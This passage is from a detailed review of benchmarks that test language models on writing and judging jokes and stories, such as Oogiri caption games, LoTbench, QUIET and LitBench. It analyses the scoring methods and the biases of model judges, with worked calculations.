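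Huang and colleagues also had models rank five replies by their number of likes. They scored each ranking with NDCG, a standard measure that gives more weight to the top places and equals 100% for a perfect order. On picture prompts, the 14 untrained models in the main comparison scored between 59% and 62%. This is little better than random ordering, although it looks respectable beside the other results. If one of the five replies has all the likes, the score by the usual formula is 100%, 63%, 50%, 43% or 39%, depending on where the model puts that reply, and a random order averages 59%. When the likes are spread more evenly, a random order averages more.

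### Training for a leap of thought

The team then trained models to play the game by making what it calls leaps of thought, jumps between ideas that seem unrelated, instead of reasoning step by step. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning hadn't improved scores on the choice items and had sometimes lowered them.

The training method, Creative Leap-of-Thought (CLoT), starts by turning Oogiri-GO into more than 600,000 exercises in writing, choosing and ranking replies. Some of the writing exercises include a hint word from the human joke, so the model learns to connect a prompt with a given idea.

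After that, the model practises with hint words that have no obvious link to the prompt. In the 2025 version of the method, a program draws 100 words from the vocabulary of the jokes and sorts them by how closely they relate to the prompt. It drops the 25 closest, which would lead to obvious jokes, and the 70 least related, which would lead to nonsense. The model writes a joke with each of the remaining five and one without a hint. It then compares its new joke with the human ones, and the joke goes into the next round of training only if the model picks it.

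CLoT thus uses the model's judgement to improve its writing, much as Saunders and colleagues did when they had a model choose between two of its own answers. But that judgement was still unreliable after the first set of exercises, when Qwen-VL, an open model with seven billion parameters, picked the human joke in only 39.2% of 3T1 picture items.

The full training raised Qwen-VL's scores on picture prompts from 23.2% to 40.4% on 3T1, from 23.1% to 37.1% on 4T1 and from 11.9% to 24.6% on 5T2. Some of this gain may have come from learning to recognise the style of the distractors rather than from better judgement of humour, because the exercises and the test both used captions by BLIP2 and rewrites by Qwen-14B as distractors. A reader survey gives better evidence about the writing. In 56 valid responses, covering 21 prompts and eight models, people strongly preferred the trained models' replies.

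### Human distractors and hidden votes

Murakami and colleagues used no machine-written distractors. They took their jokes from a Japanese site that hides vote counts until voting ends, and kept 908 prompts with about 96 replies each. In their two-option items, the correct answer is a highly rated reply to the prompt. The distractor is either a highly rated reply to a different prompt or a poorly rated reply to the same one.

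| Model or people (2025) | Distractor: a good joke for another prompt | Distractor: a poor joke for the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.0% | 61.7% |
| Crowd workers, majority of 21 | 95.0% | 59.0% |

GPT-5's score fell by 24 points and the crowd workers' by 36 when the distractor was a poor joke for the same prompt instead of a joke from another prompt. The same-prompt items resemble caption ranking, while the others resemble caption matching. There are 100 items of each kind, so the margins of error are as large as ten points, and GPT-5's lead over the workers in the last column could be luck. Some small open models scored between 42% and 45% in that column, which is within the range of guessing.

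The workers' 59% is low for a choice between one of the site's most popular jokes and one that failed there. Murakami and colleagues suspect that the workers differ from the site's users in age and interests. The site's users don't agree much with each other either. On average, the top reply to a prompt gets about 10 of the prompt's 172 votes, so most voters preferred a joke other than the "right" answer.

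Length is a mild cue even in these items, because highly rated replies averaged 14 characters and poorly rated ones 16. When the researchers gave models the length and other measurements of each reply, GPT-5's average over five tasks rose from 67.6% to 70.7%. Weaker models relied too heavily on length and chose very short replies too often.

### The fish and the alarm clock

Huang and colleagues have two objections to their own choice items. First, the model returns only its choice, so nobody can see the reason for it, and the researchers admit that they can't trace the cause of the low scores. Second, the answer can leak, since the model's training data may have included the joke from the web, or the options may give the answer away.

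Their example is a picture of a freshly caught fish flopping noisily on a table, with the reply "Vibrant alarm clock". If the options are "Alarm clock" and "Fish", a test-taker can pick the alarm clock "almost without creativity", because it is the more unusual of the two. They argue that a test of creativity should measure how creative the model is, not whether it recognises creativity in others.

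The argument is sound, but it doesn't explain the results. The models did badly on 2T1 items, when they should have done well if unusual options revealed the answer. That cue helps only a test-taker who already knows to look for the unexpected answer.

To get round both problems, the team built LoTbench, in which the model has to supply the funny part itself. It works like this:

1. The model gets the picture, a description of it and the joke with its key words missing, for instance "Vibrant" followed by a blank.
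2. It writes a guess for the blank.
3. A checker, GPT-4o mini, decides whether the guess works as well as the missing words and for the same reason.
4. If the guess fails, the model asks a yes-or-no question about the missing words, such as whether they name an appliance. GPT-4o mini answers it.
5. The model guesses again, with its failed guesses and the answers to its questions in view. Every five rounds it also gets a clue. For the alarm clock, the clues include that it is a common object at home and that it is related to sound and time.
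6. The game ends when a guess passes or after 15 rounds. The model plays each joke three times.

The check is looser than answer matching, which requires two answers to mean the same thing. Huang and colleagues look for a "different approach but equally satisfactory outcome", so a guess has to share the original's creative point and serve the same function in the joke. "Vibrant cell phone" passes even though a phone isn't a clock, but "vibrant drum" fails because a drum makes a noise but doesn't jump about as a ringing alarm clock does.

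GPT-4o mini applies this rule by reading a human explanation of why the original joke works, replacing the missing words with the guess and judging whether the explanation still holds. Without the explanation and the description of the picture, all the models the team tried as checkers performed close to random.

### Scoring LoTbench

A model that succeeds after *t* rounds scores exp(−0.2*t*), and the final result is the average over all jokes and repeats. Success after three rounds scores exp(−0.6) = 0.55, and success after ten scores exp(−2) = 0.14. Early successes therefore count heavily. A model that needs one round for one joke and 15 for another averages (0.82 + 0.05)/2 = 0.43, while a model that needs eight rounds for both scores only 0.20, even though the average number of rounds is the same.

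The team selected the benchmark's 106 jokes by hand and left out jokes that depend on special cultural knowledge. Some come from Oogiri-GO, and the team used its trained model to write new ones that the tested models could not have seen before. The masked jokes are meant to be of human quality, but people didn't write all of them.

The tested models averaged 13.65 of the 15 possible rounds. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 12.44. If an unsolved joke counts as 15 rounds and the solved ones took five on average, an average of 13.65 means the models solved about one joke in seven.

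With so few successes, small errors by the checker matter. If no model ever found a good answer but the checker wrongly passed 1.35% of guesses, the average would be (1 − 0.9865¹⁵)/0.0135, or about 13.7 rounds, almost exactly the published figure. A uniform error rate couldn't explain why some models did better than others, so the results are unlikely to be entirely due to error. But the team validated the checker on just 43 examples, and even a perfect result on 43 examples is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The yes-or-no answers are more reliable, because GPT-4o mini got up to 98% right on 130 examples.

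Huang and colleagues also had 21 people aged 13 to 44 play the game, each only in languages they knew well. They report splitting them by score into three groups of nine, which would require 27 people, so either the total or the group size is wrong. They conclude that most models showed limited creativity but were not far behind the average person. They add that people often stalled after several rounds and that the comparison is only a reference point. If people stalled because they were tired, their scores probably understate how funny they are.

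### Does a quick match show creativity?

Suppose a model fills the blank in the fish joke with "dinner guest". Some readers would find a vibrant dinner guest funnier than a vibrant alarm clock, since the guest is also the dinner. But the answer has nothing to do with ringing, so under the rules the checker should reject it. The model then has to abandon its joke and search for someone else's, and its score falls with every round.

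LoTbench accepts only answers very close to one particular good answer and rejects other good ones. This makes scoring possible without a panel of readers, but it removes most of the novelty that a creativity test should reward. A model with strange but excellent ideas will do badly because the test favours models that think like the joke's writer.

The instructions make this worse by telling the model, when it has to guess again, that its failed guesses are "neither innovative nor humorous", though the checker has found only that they differ from the hidden joke. The instructions for asking a question call the same list of guesses innovative and humorous, which is presumably a mistake.

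The later rounds also test deduction. Once the model has learned that the answer is a noisy household object related to time, it can work out "alarm clock" as it would in a game of twenty questions. A score based only on the first guess would come closer to measuring wit, but most models might then score almost nothing.

In support of LoTbench, Huang and colleagues report that its results correlate strongly with scores on MMMU, a set of questions about images from many academic subjects, while their choice and ranking items correlate with MMMU only weakly. They argue that knowledge and perception are the basis of creativity, so a good test of creativity should agree with a test of those abilities. A simpler explanation is that both LoTbench and MMMU require a model to understand a picture, follow long instructions and reason from what it knows, and strong models do all three better. The weak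 correlation for the choice items is also to be expected, because many of the scores lie near or below chance.

A strong correlation with an academic exam could count against the claim that LoTbench measures creativity, because a creativity test should measure something the exam misses. LoTbench's *LLM's Creativity Leaderboard* lists its results as creativity scores, but the paper is more careful and acknowledges that the number of rounds needed to reach a chosen joke isn't the only possible definition of creativity. That number is better described as a measure of how readily a model finds a particular joke when given hints.

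### People and models rate the same replies

A more direct way to test joke writing is to have readers judge the jokes instead of comparing them with a reference joke. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues did this for 200 prompts, half text and half pictures, in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025, published at AAAI 2026). They took the prompts from Oogiri-GO and from Oogiri-Chaya, a site that hides votes while people are judging.

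Each prompt had eight replies. Three were human replies: the one with the most votes, one with an average number and the one with the fewest. Another was a popular joke from an unrelated prompt. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a funny reply, and GPT-4.1 also wrote a serious one. Four native speakers of Japanese rated each reply from 0 to 4 for novelty, clarity, relevance, intelligence, empathy (how easily the reader can relate to the reply) and overall funniness. No rater saw more than one reply to the same prompt. The three models then rated all the replies on the same scales.

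The average ratings for funniness were:

| Reply | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Joke from an unrelated prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4.1, serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4.1, funny | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
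| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |

Human raters judged the jokes by models from spring 2025 to be better than the least popular human replies and much worse than the most popular. Gemini scored 1.80, slightly below the average human reply at 1.91, but with 200 prompts a gap of that size could be due to chance.

The models judged funniness poorly. People gave jokes from unrelated prompts the lowest score, while Gemini rated them about as highly as the best human replies. Across all replies, the rank correlation between human and model ratings of funniness was 0.27 for Claude, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini. Averaging only four human ratings leaves noise that lowers these correlations, but noise doesn't explain Gemini's high ratings for irrelevant jokes. Murakami and colleagues found the same weakness with choice items, where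 Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the reply that belonged to the prompt only 62% of the time. Since the weakness appeared in both formats, it probably comes from the model and not from the rating scale.

Sakabe and colleagues also report that the models predicted the order of the three human replies with an accuracy of 51% to 54%, which they take as some ability to see which is funnier. This accuracy probably refers to putting two replies in the right order, because the differences in the models' average ratings are tiny. Guessing would achieve 50% on that task, so the result would be barely better than chance. The result would be good if success meant putting all three replies in the right order, since guessing would then achieve only 17%.

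### Empathy, novelty and a taste for machine jokes

Of the five qualities other than funniness, empathy had the largest gap between the models' replies and the best human ones. One prompt asks players to tear up a coupon and say a line. The top human reply, "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'", scored 3.00 for empathy and 2.00 for funniness. GPT-4.1's reply, "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?", scored 1.25 and 0.75.

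Funniness correlated most strongly with empathy in the human ratings and with novelty in the models' ratings. Sakabe and colleagues infer that people and models have different senses of humour. The choice of replies may account for part of the difference, though, because a quarter of them were either unrelated jokes or serious replies. People found the unrelated jokes novel but unfunny, which weakens the correlation between novelty and funniness in their ratings. GPT-4.1 found the serious replies easy to relate to but neither novel nor funny, which strengthens that correlation in its ratings and weakens the one between empathy and funniness. Ratings on one scale can also affect ratings on another, since someone who laughs at a joke may be more inclined to call it relatable.

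The models rated machine-written jokes about as highly as the best human ones, or higher. Sakabe and colleagues call this self-preference, but a general preference for machine-written jokes fits the figures better, because GPT-4.1 and Claude both rated Gemini's replies above their own.

### The best writer was the worst judge

The same three models both wrote replies and rated jokes, which no group of models had done in the caption studies, and their ranking on one task was the reverse of their ranking on the other. Gemini wrote the funniest replies but agreed least with people about what was funny, while Claude wrote the least funny replies and agreed most. The gap between these two is probably too large to be due to chance on either task, but GPT-4.1's place between them is less certain. With three models, a complete reversal would occur by chance one time in six, so this doesn't prove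 that better writers are worse judges. Still, a developer who chose among these three by how closely their joke ratings matched people's would have picked the weakest writer.

All three of these poor judges still ranked Gemini's jokes first, GPT-4.1's second and Claude's third, as the human raters did, although the average scores Claude gave were very close together. Averaging over 200 prompts largely cancelled out the judges' errors on single jokes, but not their shared bias towards machine-written jokes. Anyone who used GPT-4.1 or Claude as a judge to check whether models had caught up with the best human players would have concluded that models had already overtaken them.

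## Stories: choosing an ending, filling gaps and scoring whole texts

Early story tests for language models covered only the ending. *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) introduced the Story Cloze Test, in which a model reads the first four sentences of a story about everyday life and picks the fifth from two options. The researchers showed crowd workers the openings of 13,500 stories and asked them to write a right ending and a wrong one for each. Both endings had to include a character from the story and make logical sense, according to *Incorporating Structured Commonsense Knowledge in Story Completion* (2018), so a model couldn't reject the wrong one just for being off the subject. Raters then read each story with each ending, and the researchers kept an item only if every rater accepted the right ending and rejected the wrong one.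 This left 3,742 items, or 28%.

### The expected ending

This filter removes items with a doubtful key, but it also favours endings that everybody expects. Suppose a story goes: "Mara left her umbrella on the bus. That afternoon it rained. She ran into a second-hand shop. It had one umbrella for sale." The right ending might be "Mara bought it and walked home dry", and the wrong one "Mara was glad that the sun was out." A better writer might end with "Mara found her own name on the handle." A single puzzled rater would be enough to remove the item if this were the right ending, and the item would be unfair if it were the wrong one.

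The wording of an ending can also reveal whether it is correct. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017) points out that the same person wrote both endings, one to complete a coherent story and the other to make the story incoherent. People may write differently when the ending is meant to be wrong.

Each item in *SWAG* (2018) starts with part of a video caption, and the correct ending is what the caption goes on to describe. A small language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each opening. In a process called adversarial filtering, the researchers then trained a classifier to tell real endings from machine-written ones, replaced the wrong endings it recognised, and repeated this until the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

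Such a filter protects only against classifiers about as strong as the one that did the filtering. *HellaSwag* repeated the process with BERT, a stronger language model, but BERT's accuracy on endings like SWAG's never fell below about 75%. It dropped below 30% when an early GPT model wrote the endings, so HellaSwag used those. They no longer provide that protection, since the trained Qwen3-4B reaches 87% accuracy from the choices alone.

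HellaSwag would not test storytelling even with better distractors. SWAG's researchers wanted wrong endings that used the right vocabulary but made little physical sense, and the correct ending in both tests is an ordinary continuation. A model does well by knowing what usually happens next. That is a reasonable test of common sense, as the researchers intended, but writers often have to avoid the expected continuation.

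### QUIET: a story with linked gaps

*QUIET* (Zou and Xu, May 2026) requires the model to fill 36 gaps in a mystery story in Chinese, with no options to choose from, and return the complete story. The narrator has something wrong with their brain, and the model decides what the problem is, what job it makes possible and what object the narrator must always carry.

The gaps form seven groups. Each group has its own requirements, 20 in all, which work like an examiner's marking scheme. In the first group, for example, the condition must cause pain, and the job must depend on it and be one that ordinary people can't do. Later groups build on these choices. The object has to fit in a coat pocket, and the narrator needs a good reason for not using a phone. A careless choice in the first paragraph can therefore make a later requirement very hard to meet.

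The model also gets the text after each gap, unlike in the Story Cloze Test. This matters for planning because a detail, such as a name on an umbrella handle, may seem pointless until a later sentence gives it meaning.

The basic scoring formula is

score = satisfy × (1 + surprise)

where both quantities run from 0 to 1. *Satisfy* is how well an answer meets its requirement, and *surprise* is how far it departs from the usual answer. Suppose the requirement is to explain why the narrator isn't using a phone, and three models give these answers:

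| Answer (invented example) | Satisfy | Surprise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone stole it." | 1 | 0.2 | 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 |
| "Every ringtone sounds to me like my brother crying." | 1 | 0.8 | 1 × 1.8 = 1.8 |
| "The sea is full of spoons." | 0 | 0.9 | 0 × 1.9 = 0 |

The third answer would score 0 however surprising it was, but surprise can make up for a partial failure. An answer with 0.7 for satisfy and 0.8 for surprise scores 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26, slightly more than the stolen-phone answer. A correct but wholly predictable answer scores 1, whereas it would score 0 under the plain product of novelty and quality described earlier.

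In practice, Zou and Xu apply the formula to each group of gaps, using the group's averages for satisfy and surprise. Each of the seven groups can earn at most two points, so the maximum total is 14.

### What counts as surprise

To measure surprise, Zou and Xu turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They average the embeddings of all 12 models' answers to the same gap, measure how far each answer's embedding is from that average, and divide each distance by the largest one for that gap.

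A model's surprise score therefore depends on which other models took part. The division also means that the oddest of the 12 answers always gets a 1, even if all 12 are nearly the same. Both inspired and clumsy answers can be far from the average, and the distance doesn't distinguish between them.

| Model | Satisfy | Surprise | Total out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.763 | 0.643 | 8.69 |
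| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.706 | 0.697 | 8.44 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.677 | 0.771 | 8.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.757 | 0.589 | 8.38 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.693 | 0.689 | 8.18 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.691 | 0.679 | 8.11 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.726 | 0.584 | 8.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.686 | 0.687 | 8.03 |
| Hy3 preview | 0.684 | 0.607 | 7.67 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.649 | 0.679 | 7.62 |
| ERNIE 5.1 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 7.46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.538 | 0.720 | 6.44 |

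The models come from 2025 and 2026, except for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Zou and Xu date to 2022. It has the second-highest surprise score, but Zou and Xu suspect that its answers stand out because it belongs to an older generation, not because they are inventive. Surprise scores also change other models' overall ranks considerably. GLM-5.1 rises from ninth on meeting the requirements to third overall, and GPT-5.4 mini falls from third to a tie for seventh.

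Zou and Xu tried 14 ways of combining the scores, and each time GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked last and the Gemini models ranked highest. The result therefore doesn't depend on the exact formula, but another story might give a different order. Each model filled in one story once, and the gaps in that story depend on one another, so the 36 gaps give much less information than 36 separate stories would. GPT-3.5 Turbo's last place is believable, but the 0.06-point difference between second and fourth place is meaningless.

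In March 2026, before the scoring existed, a collaborator gave the same story to 135 literary enthusiasts. 100 gave up partway, 31 finished with obvious choices, such as a detective with amnesia, and four made a shortlist with answers that still needed light editing. Zou and Xu see the dropouts as evidence that people, unlike models, notice when their earlier choices have left them stuck. Some participants did say this, but volunteers can also quit because they lose interest, and the models had instructions to fill every gap. Zou and Xu also conclude that no model matched the four shortlisted entries, although nobody scored those entries by the same rules.

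### Krippendorff's alpha and the claim of objectivity

Three models judged whether the answers met the requirements: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Each scored all 20 requirements for all 12 stories from 0 to 5. Zou and Xu measured how well the judges agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, here the average squared difference between two judges' scores for the same answer. *D*ₑ is the expected disagreement, the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole collection. If the judges always agree, *D*ₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. If their scores for the same answer differ as much as scores picked at random, alpha is 0.

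Suppose two judges score four answers. One gives 5, 4, 1 and 1, and the other gives 3, 4, 3 and 3. The squared differences are 4, 0, 4 and 4, so *D*ₒ is 3. The eight scores form 28 possible pairs, whose average squared difference is 4, so *D*ₑ is 4 and alpha is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The judges agree on the second answer, but one thinks the last two nearly fail and the other thinks they are fairly good.

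The judges in QUIET had an alpha of 0.270, almost as low as in this example. Zou and Xu give 0.5 to 0.7 as typical for judges of factual answers. When the judges scored the same stories on a coarser scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, alpha was 0.273. If they had agreed on the broad verdicts and differed only by an occasional point, the coarser scale should have raised alpha. It barely changed, so the judges probably disagreed about what it takes to meet a requirement.

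Alpha may understate how reliable the ranking is. It counts a constant difference in harshness as disagreement, although a judge who is equally harsh to everyone leaves the ranking unchanged. It also falls when most answers deserve similar scores, because the expected disagreement is then small. The ranking also averages over three judges and 20 requirements, which removes some of the random error.

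But a low alpha casts doubt on the claim that the scoring is objective. Zou and Xu describe the check on requirements as logical reasoning, closer to marking an exam than to reviewing literature. Three strong models doing simple logic should mostly agree. The scale also leaves room for taste, since a 4 means an answer meets the requirement without flaws and a 5 means it is also "elegantly executed". Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a rule in the last group by using medicine as the key object, yet still scored 0.87 for that group. Zou and Xu concede that some subjectivity remains and propose giving the judges sample answers that human experts have scored.

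QUIET tests production, which the older story tests do not. It automates the application of a marking scheme, but disagreement over what the scheme requires remains.

### Whole stories and Reddit votes

A whole story has no marking scheme, so researchers usually ask which of two stories people prefer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its answers from a Reddit forum where users post short stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from 2023 onwards. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as the correct answer.

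Stories that appear early have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story appeared later. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs whose votes differed by less than 25%. They found that the more popular story was the longer one in 65% of pairs, so a judge could have scored 65% by always picking the longer story. To prevent this, they removed pairs until the longer story won only half the time.

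Surprise can count in a story's favour here, unlike in the Story Cloze Test. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or clever punchline, while many of the losers were dry or confusing.

They tested ordinary language models as judges and also trained reward models, which learn from people's choices to score a text. The simplest kind gives each story a number *r* and uses the Bradley-Terry formula from the joke rankings, with *e*^*r* as the story's strength. A story that scores 1 higher than another then has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the model to give higher numbers to the stories people preferred. Fein and colleagues used 43,827 pairs of older stories from the same forum.

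| Judge (2025) | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Chance level | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| Best trained model that writes out its reasoning first | 74% |
| Best trained reward model, based on Llama 8B | 78% |

"Untrained" here means not trained for this task. With 2,480 pairs, the margin of error is about two points, so the trained model's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is real. The quality of the training pairs mattered more than their number. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times reached only 65%. Another, trained on about a million pairs without the correction for length, reached 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

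Fein and colleagues then tested whether the trained reward model could also judge machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each 64. Between 10 and 13 people compared each pair. They chose the story the reward model had picked as best 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

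The 78% figure measures agreement with the combined votes of many users, while the 57% figure measures agreement with single readers, who differ among themselves, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, the 57% comes from pairing the stories that the reward model ranked first and last among 64. If about 40% of readers prefer the last-ranked story to the first, the model can't be much help in choosing between two stories that it ranks close together.

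### When both texts are competent

Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, suspected that judges often succeed by noticing mistakes. They built WritingPreferenceBench from 1,800 pairs of machine-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The texts include fiction and poetry as well as speeches, advertisements and other practical writing. The researchers removed texts with serious errors. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality.

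On these pairs, 14 language models from 2025 agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average. The best in English was Doubao 1.5 Pro with 68.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. Scores also varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 80% on English poems and 34.8% on English scripts, but some genres have only about 20 pairs, so such extremes are less surprising.

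The headline figure of 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning is the English score of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The two others of this kind scored between 50% and 63%, no better than good untrained judges. The average of 52.7% for ordinary reward models may also be unreliable, because two of the four have almost identical English scores in every genre, which is probably a copying error.

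It is hard to say how much of the fall from LitBench's 73% to 53.9% is due to the missing errors, because the writers, genres and readers also changed. The key may also be less certain than it seems. Ying and colleagues kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, but when three people each choose between two texts, at least two always agree, so this rule removes little apart from ties. A stronger condition was that the two texts had to differ by at least one point in score. Without knowing how often another trained reader would match the key, nobody can tell whether 68.7% is mediocre or close to the best possible. Length may not be fully controlled either, since the preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the others.

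### LitBench scores in October 2026

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported new LitBench scores in October. Six open reward models with 3 to 14 billion parameters scored between 57.4% and 69.8%. The team's own best model, built on Gemma 3 12B, scored 69.6%, up from 67.0% before training. These scores are all below the 78% of 2025, but the 2025 model learned only from stories on that one forum, while Li and colleagues trained theirs on a mixture that also covered code, mathematics, safety and general advice. The comparison therefore suggests that a high score on LitBench depends a good deal on learning its voters' taste, not that judges have got worse. The study did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

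Li and colleagues also point out that a judge with only two possible verdicts can easily be right for the wrong reason, and that training that rewards correct verdicts then rewards the bad reasoning too. They compared their models' written reasons with human ones on a set of general requests. When training did not reward good reasons, the Gemma model's reasons were unreliable for 26% of its correct verdicts. When it did, the share was still 17%.

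### Scores for single stories

A judge can also score one story at a time, which makes it easier to see when the judge fails to tell stories apart. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) compared such scores with human ones. It used 100 human stories from the same Reddit forum and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A group of 115 people and one model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. Neither the people nor the judge was told who had written each story.

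For the human-written stories, Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and people's scores was 0.23 for creativity, 0.01 for surprise and 0.31 for elaboration (richness of detail). If there are no ties, a tau of 0.23 means that the judge and the people put about 62% of pairs of stories in the same order, and a tau of 0.01 means they did so for 50.5% of pairs, which is close to chance.

The judge also gave much higher creativity scores than human raters did. It gave human stories an average of 4.90 and every machine-written story the full 5. Human raters averaged 3.16 for human stories and 3.27 for machine-written ones, a difference that chance could explain. Their creativity scores correlated most strongly with qualities such as novelty, surprise and value, while the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration, so detail probably raised its creativity scores.

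Some of the mismatch comes from the set-up. An average of 4.90 could consist of 90 fives and ten fours, and a judge that uses the scale like this can't rank 100 stories well, even if its judgement is good. The human scores were also noisy, since each story had only about two ratings. Most raters were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in translation. Better human data would probably raise the correlations somewhat, but it wouldn't explain why the judge gave every machine-written story full marks. Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, and a stronger one might do better.

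### Measures that need no judge

Automatic measures might be able to replace the judge. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model judge with three of them. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the words of a text. The Creativity Index is the share of a text's wording that doesn't appear in a large collection of web pages. The third measure counts repeated sentence patterns, such as "her life takes a turn when she meets".

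They tried these measures on summaries of film plots, 150 by people and 150 by language models. In a check on 100 pairs, annotators found the human plot more creative in 88. Perplexity was slightly higher for the machine-written plots, meaning they were more surprising by that measure. The Creativity Index and the sentence patterns did separate the two groups, with the index averaging 0.72 for people and 0.53 for models. But the index may have detected machine-written text rather than creativity. Tutone and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the index and people's creativity ratings for stories.

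The model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an accuracy of 51% on the plots, which is close to chance. A plot needed at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality to count as creative, and the judge scored so strictly that only three of the 300 plots passed, all written by people. Its average scores were more informative, at 2.69 for human plots and 2.02 for machine-written ones. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, these averages and the spread of the scores imply that a random human plot would outscore a random machine-written one about 76% of the time. The low accuracy therefore came mostly from the pass mark, not from an inability to tell the plots apart. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the judge has to pick a winner, however strict it is.

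This judge preferred human plots, while the one in the later study preferred machine-written stories. The two studies used different judges and different texts. Human readers strongly preferred the human plots in the earlier study but saw little difference in the later one. Whether model judges favour machine writing may therefore depend on the model and the kind of text.

### Order, length and labels

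Pairwise comparison has its own weaknesses. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) lists three known biases of model judges, which tend to favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because they wrote it. The paper then tests a fourth bias, sensitivity to labels that have nothing to do with quality.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. The researchers added a line about each story's origin, such as "written by a human author" or "generated by an unknown source", then swapped the two lines without moving the stories. GPT-4o picked the first story 78% of the time when it was labelled "human" and 64% when it was labelled "unknown". When the labels were "human" and "language model", Gemini picked the first story 83% of the time when it had the "human" label and 61% when it had the other. GPT-4o also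 picked the first story more often when it was dated 2025 (77%) than when it was dated 1950 (61%).

The judges cited only qualities of the writing and never mentioned the labels, so reading their reasons alone would not have revealed the bias. Researchers can find such a bias by changing the label and checking whether the verdict changes.

Both judges picked the first story more than half the time under every combination of labels. This looks like a position bias, but the pairs could also have listed the more popular story first. In that case, GPT-4o's average of 71% over the two versions of the human and unknown test would be its accuracy, close to the 70% that GPT-4.1 scored on LitBench. On factual explanations, the same judges picked the first answer only about half the time.

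The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs and is right about 48 of them. On the other 40, it picks whichever story comes first, so it is right in one of the two orders. Its average accuracy over both orders is therefore (48 + 20) / 100, or 68%. If the researcher counts only the 60 consistent pairs, accuracy is 48 / 60, or 80%, and the other 40 pairs have no usable verdict. Fein and colleagues report the average over both orders. Reporting both figures would also show how often the judge was only following the order.

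Balancing the pairs for length, as LitBench does, stops a judge from gaining by preferring long stories. It doesn't remove the preference, which can still affect the judge's choices between new stories of unequal length. A test of writers can limit the problem by asking all of them for a similar length, as Tutone and colleagues did by asking for 200 to 500 words.

Hiding the author's name prevents it from influencing a judge, but the judge may still favour writing that resembles its own. It is safer to use several judges from different companies and exclude the models being tested. QUIET uses judges from different companies, but two of its three judges were also being tested, and the third belongs to the same family as the two highest-ranked models. Favouritism can't be ruled out from the published scores, though these overlaps don't prove it.

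Asking judges to reason more has mixed results. Lu and colleagues got their best results when the judge analysed strengths and weaknesses before scoring against a detailed list of criteria. In LitBench, written reasoning made the trained judges less accurate, and on WritingPreferenceBench the reasoning models had no consistent advantage. Tutone and colleagues had more success asking about one quality at a time, because a judge that scored all 11 qualities together tended to give a fluent story high marks for everything.

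These steps make a judge more consistent, but the only way to tell whether its judgements are right is to compare them with human readers' judgements on the same kind of text.

### Judging stories and writing them

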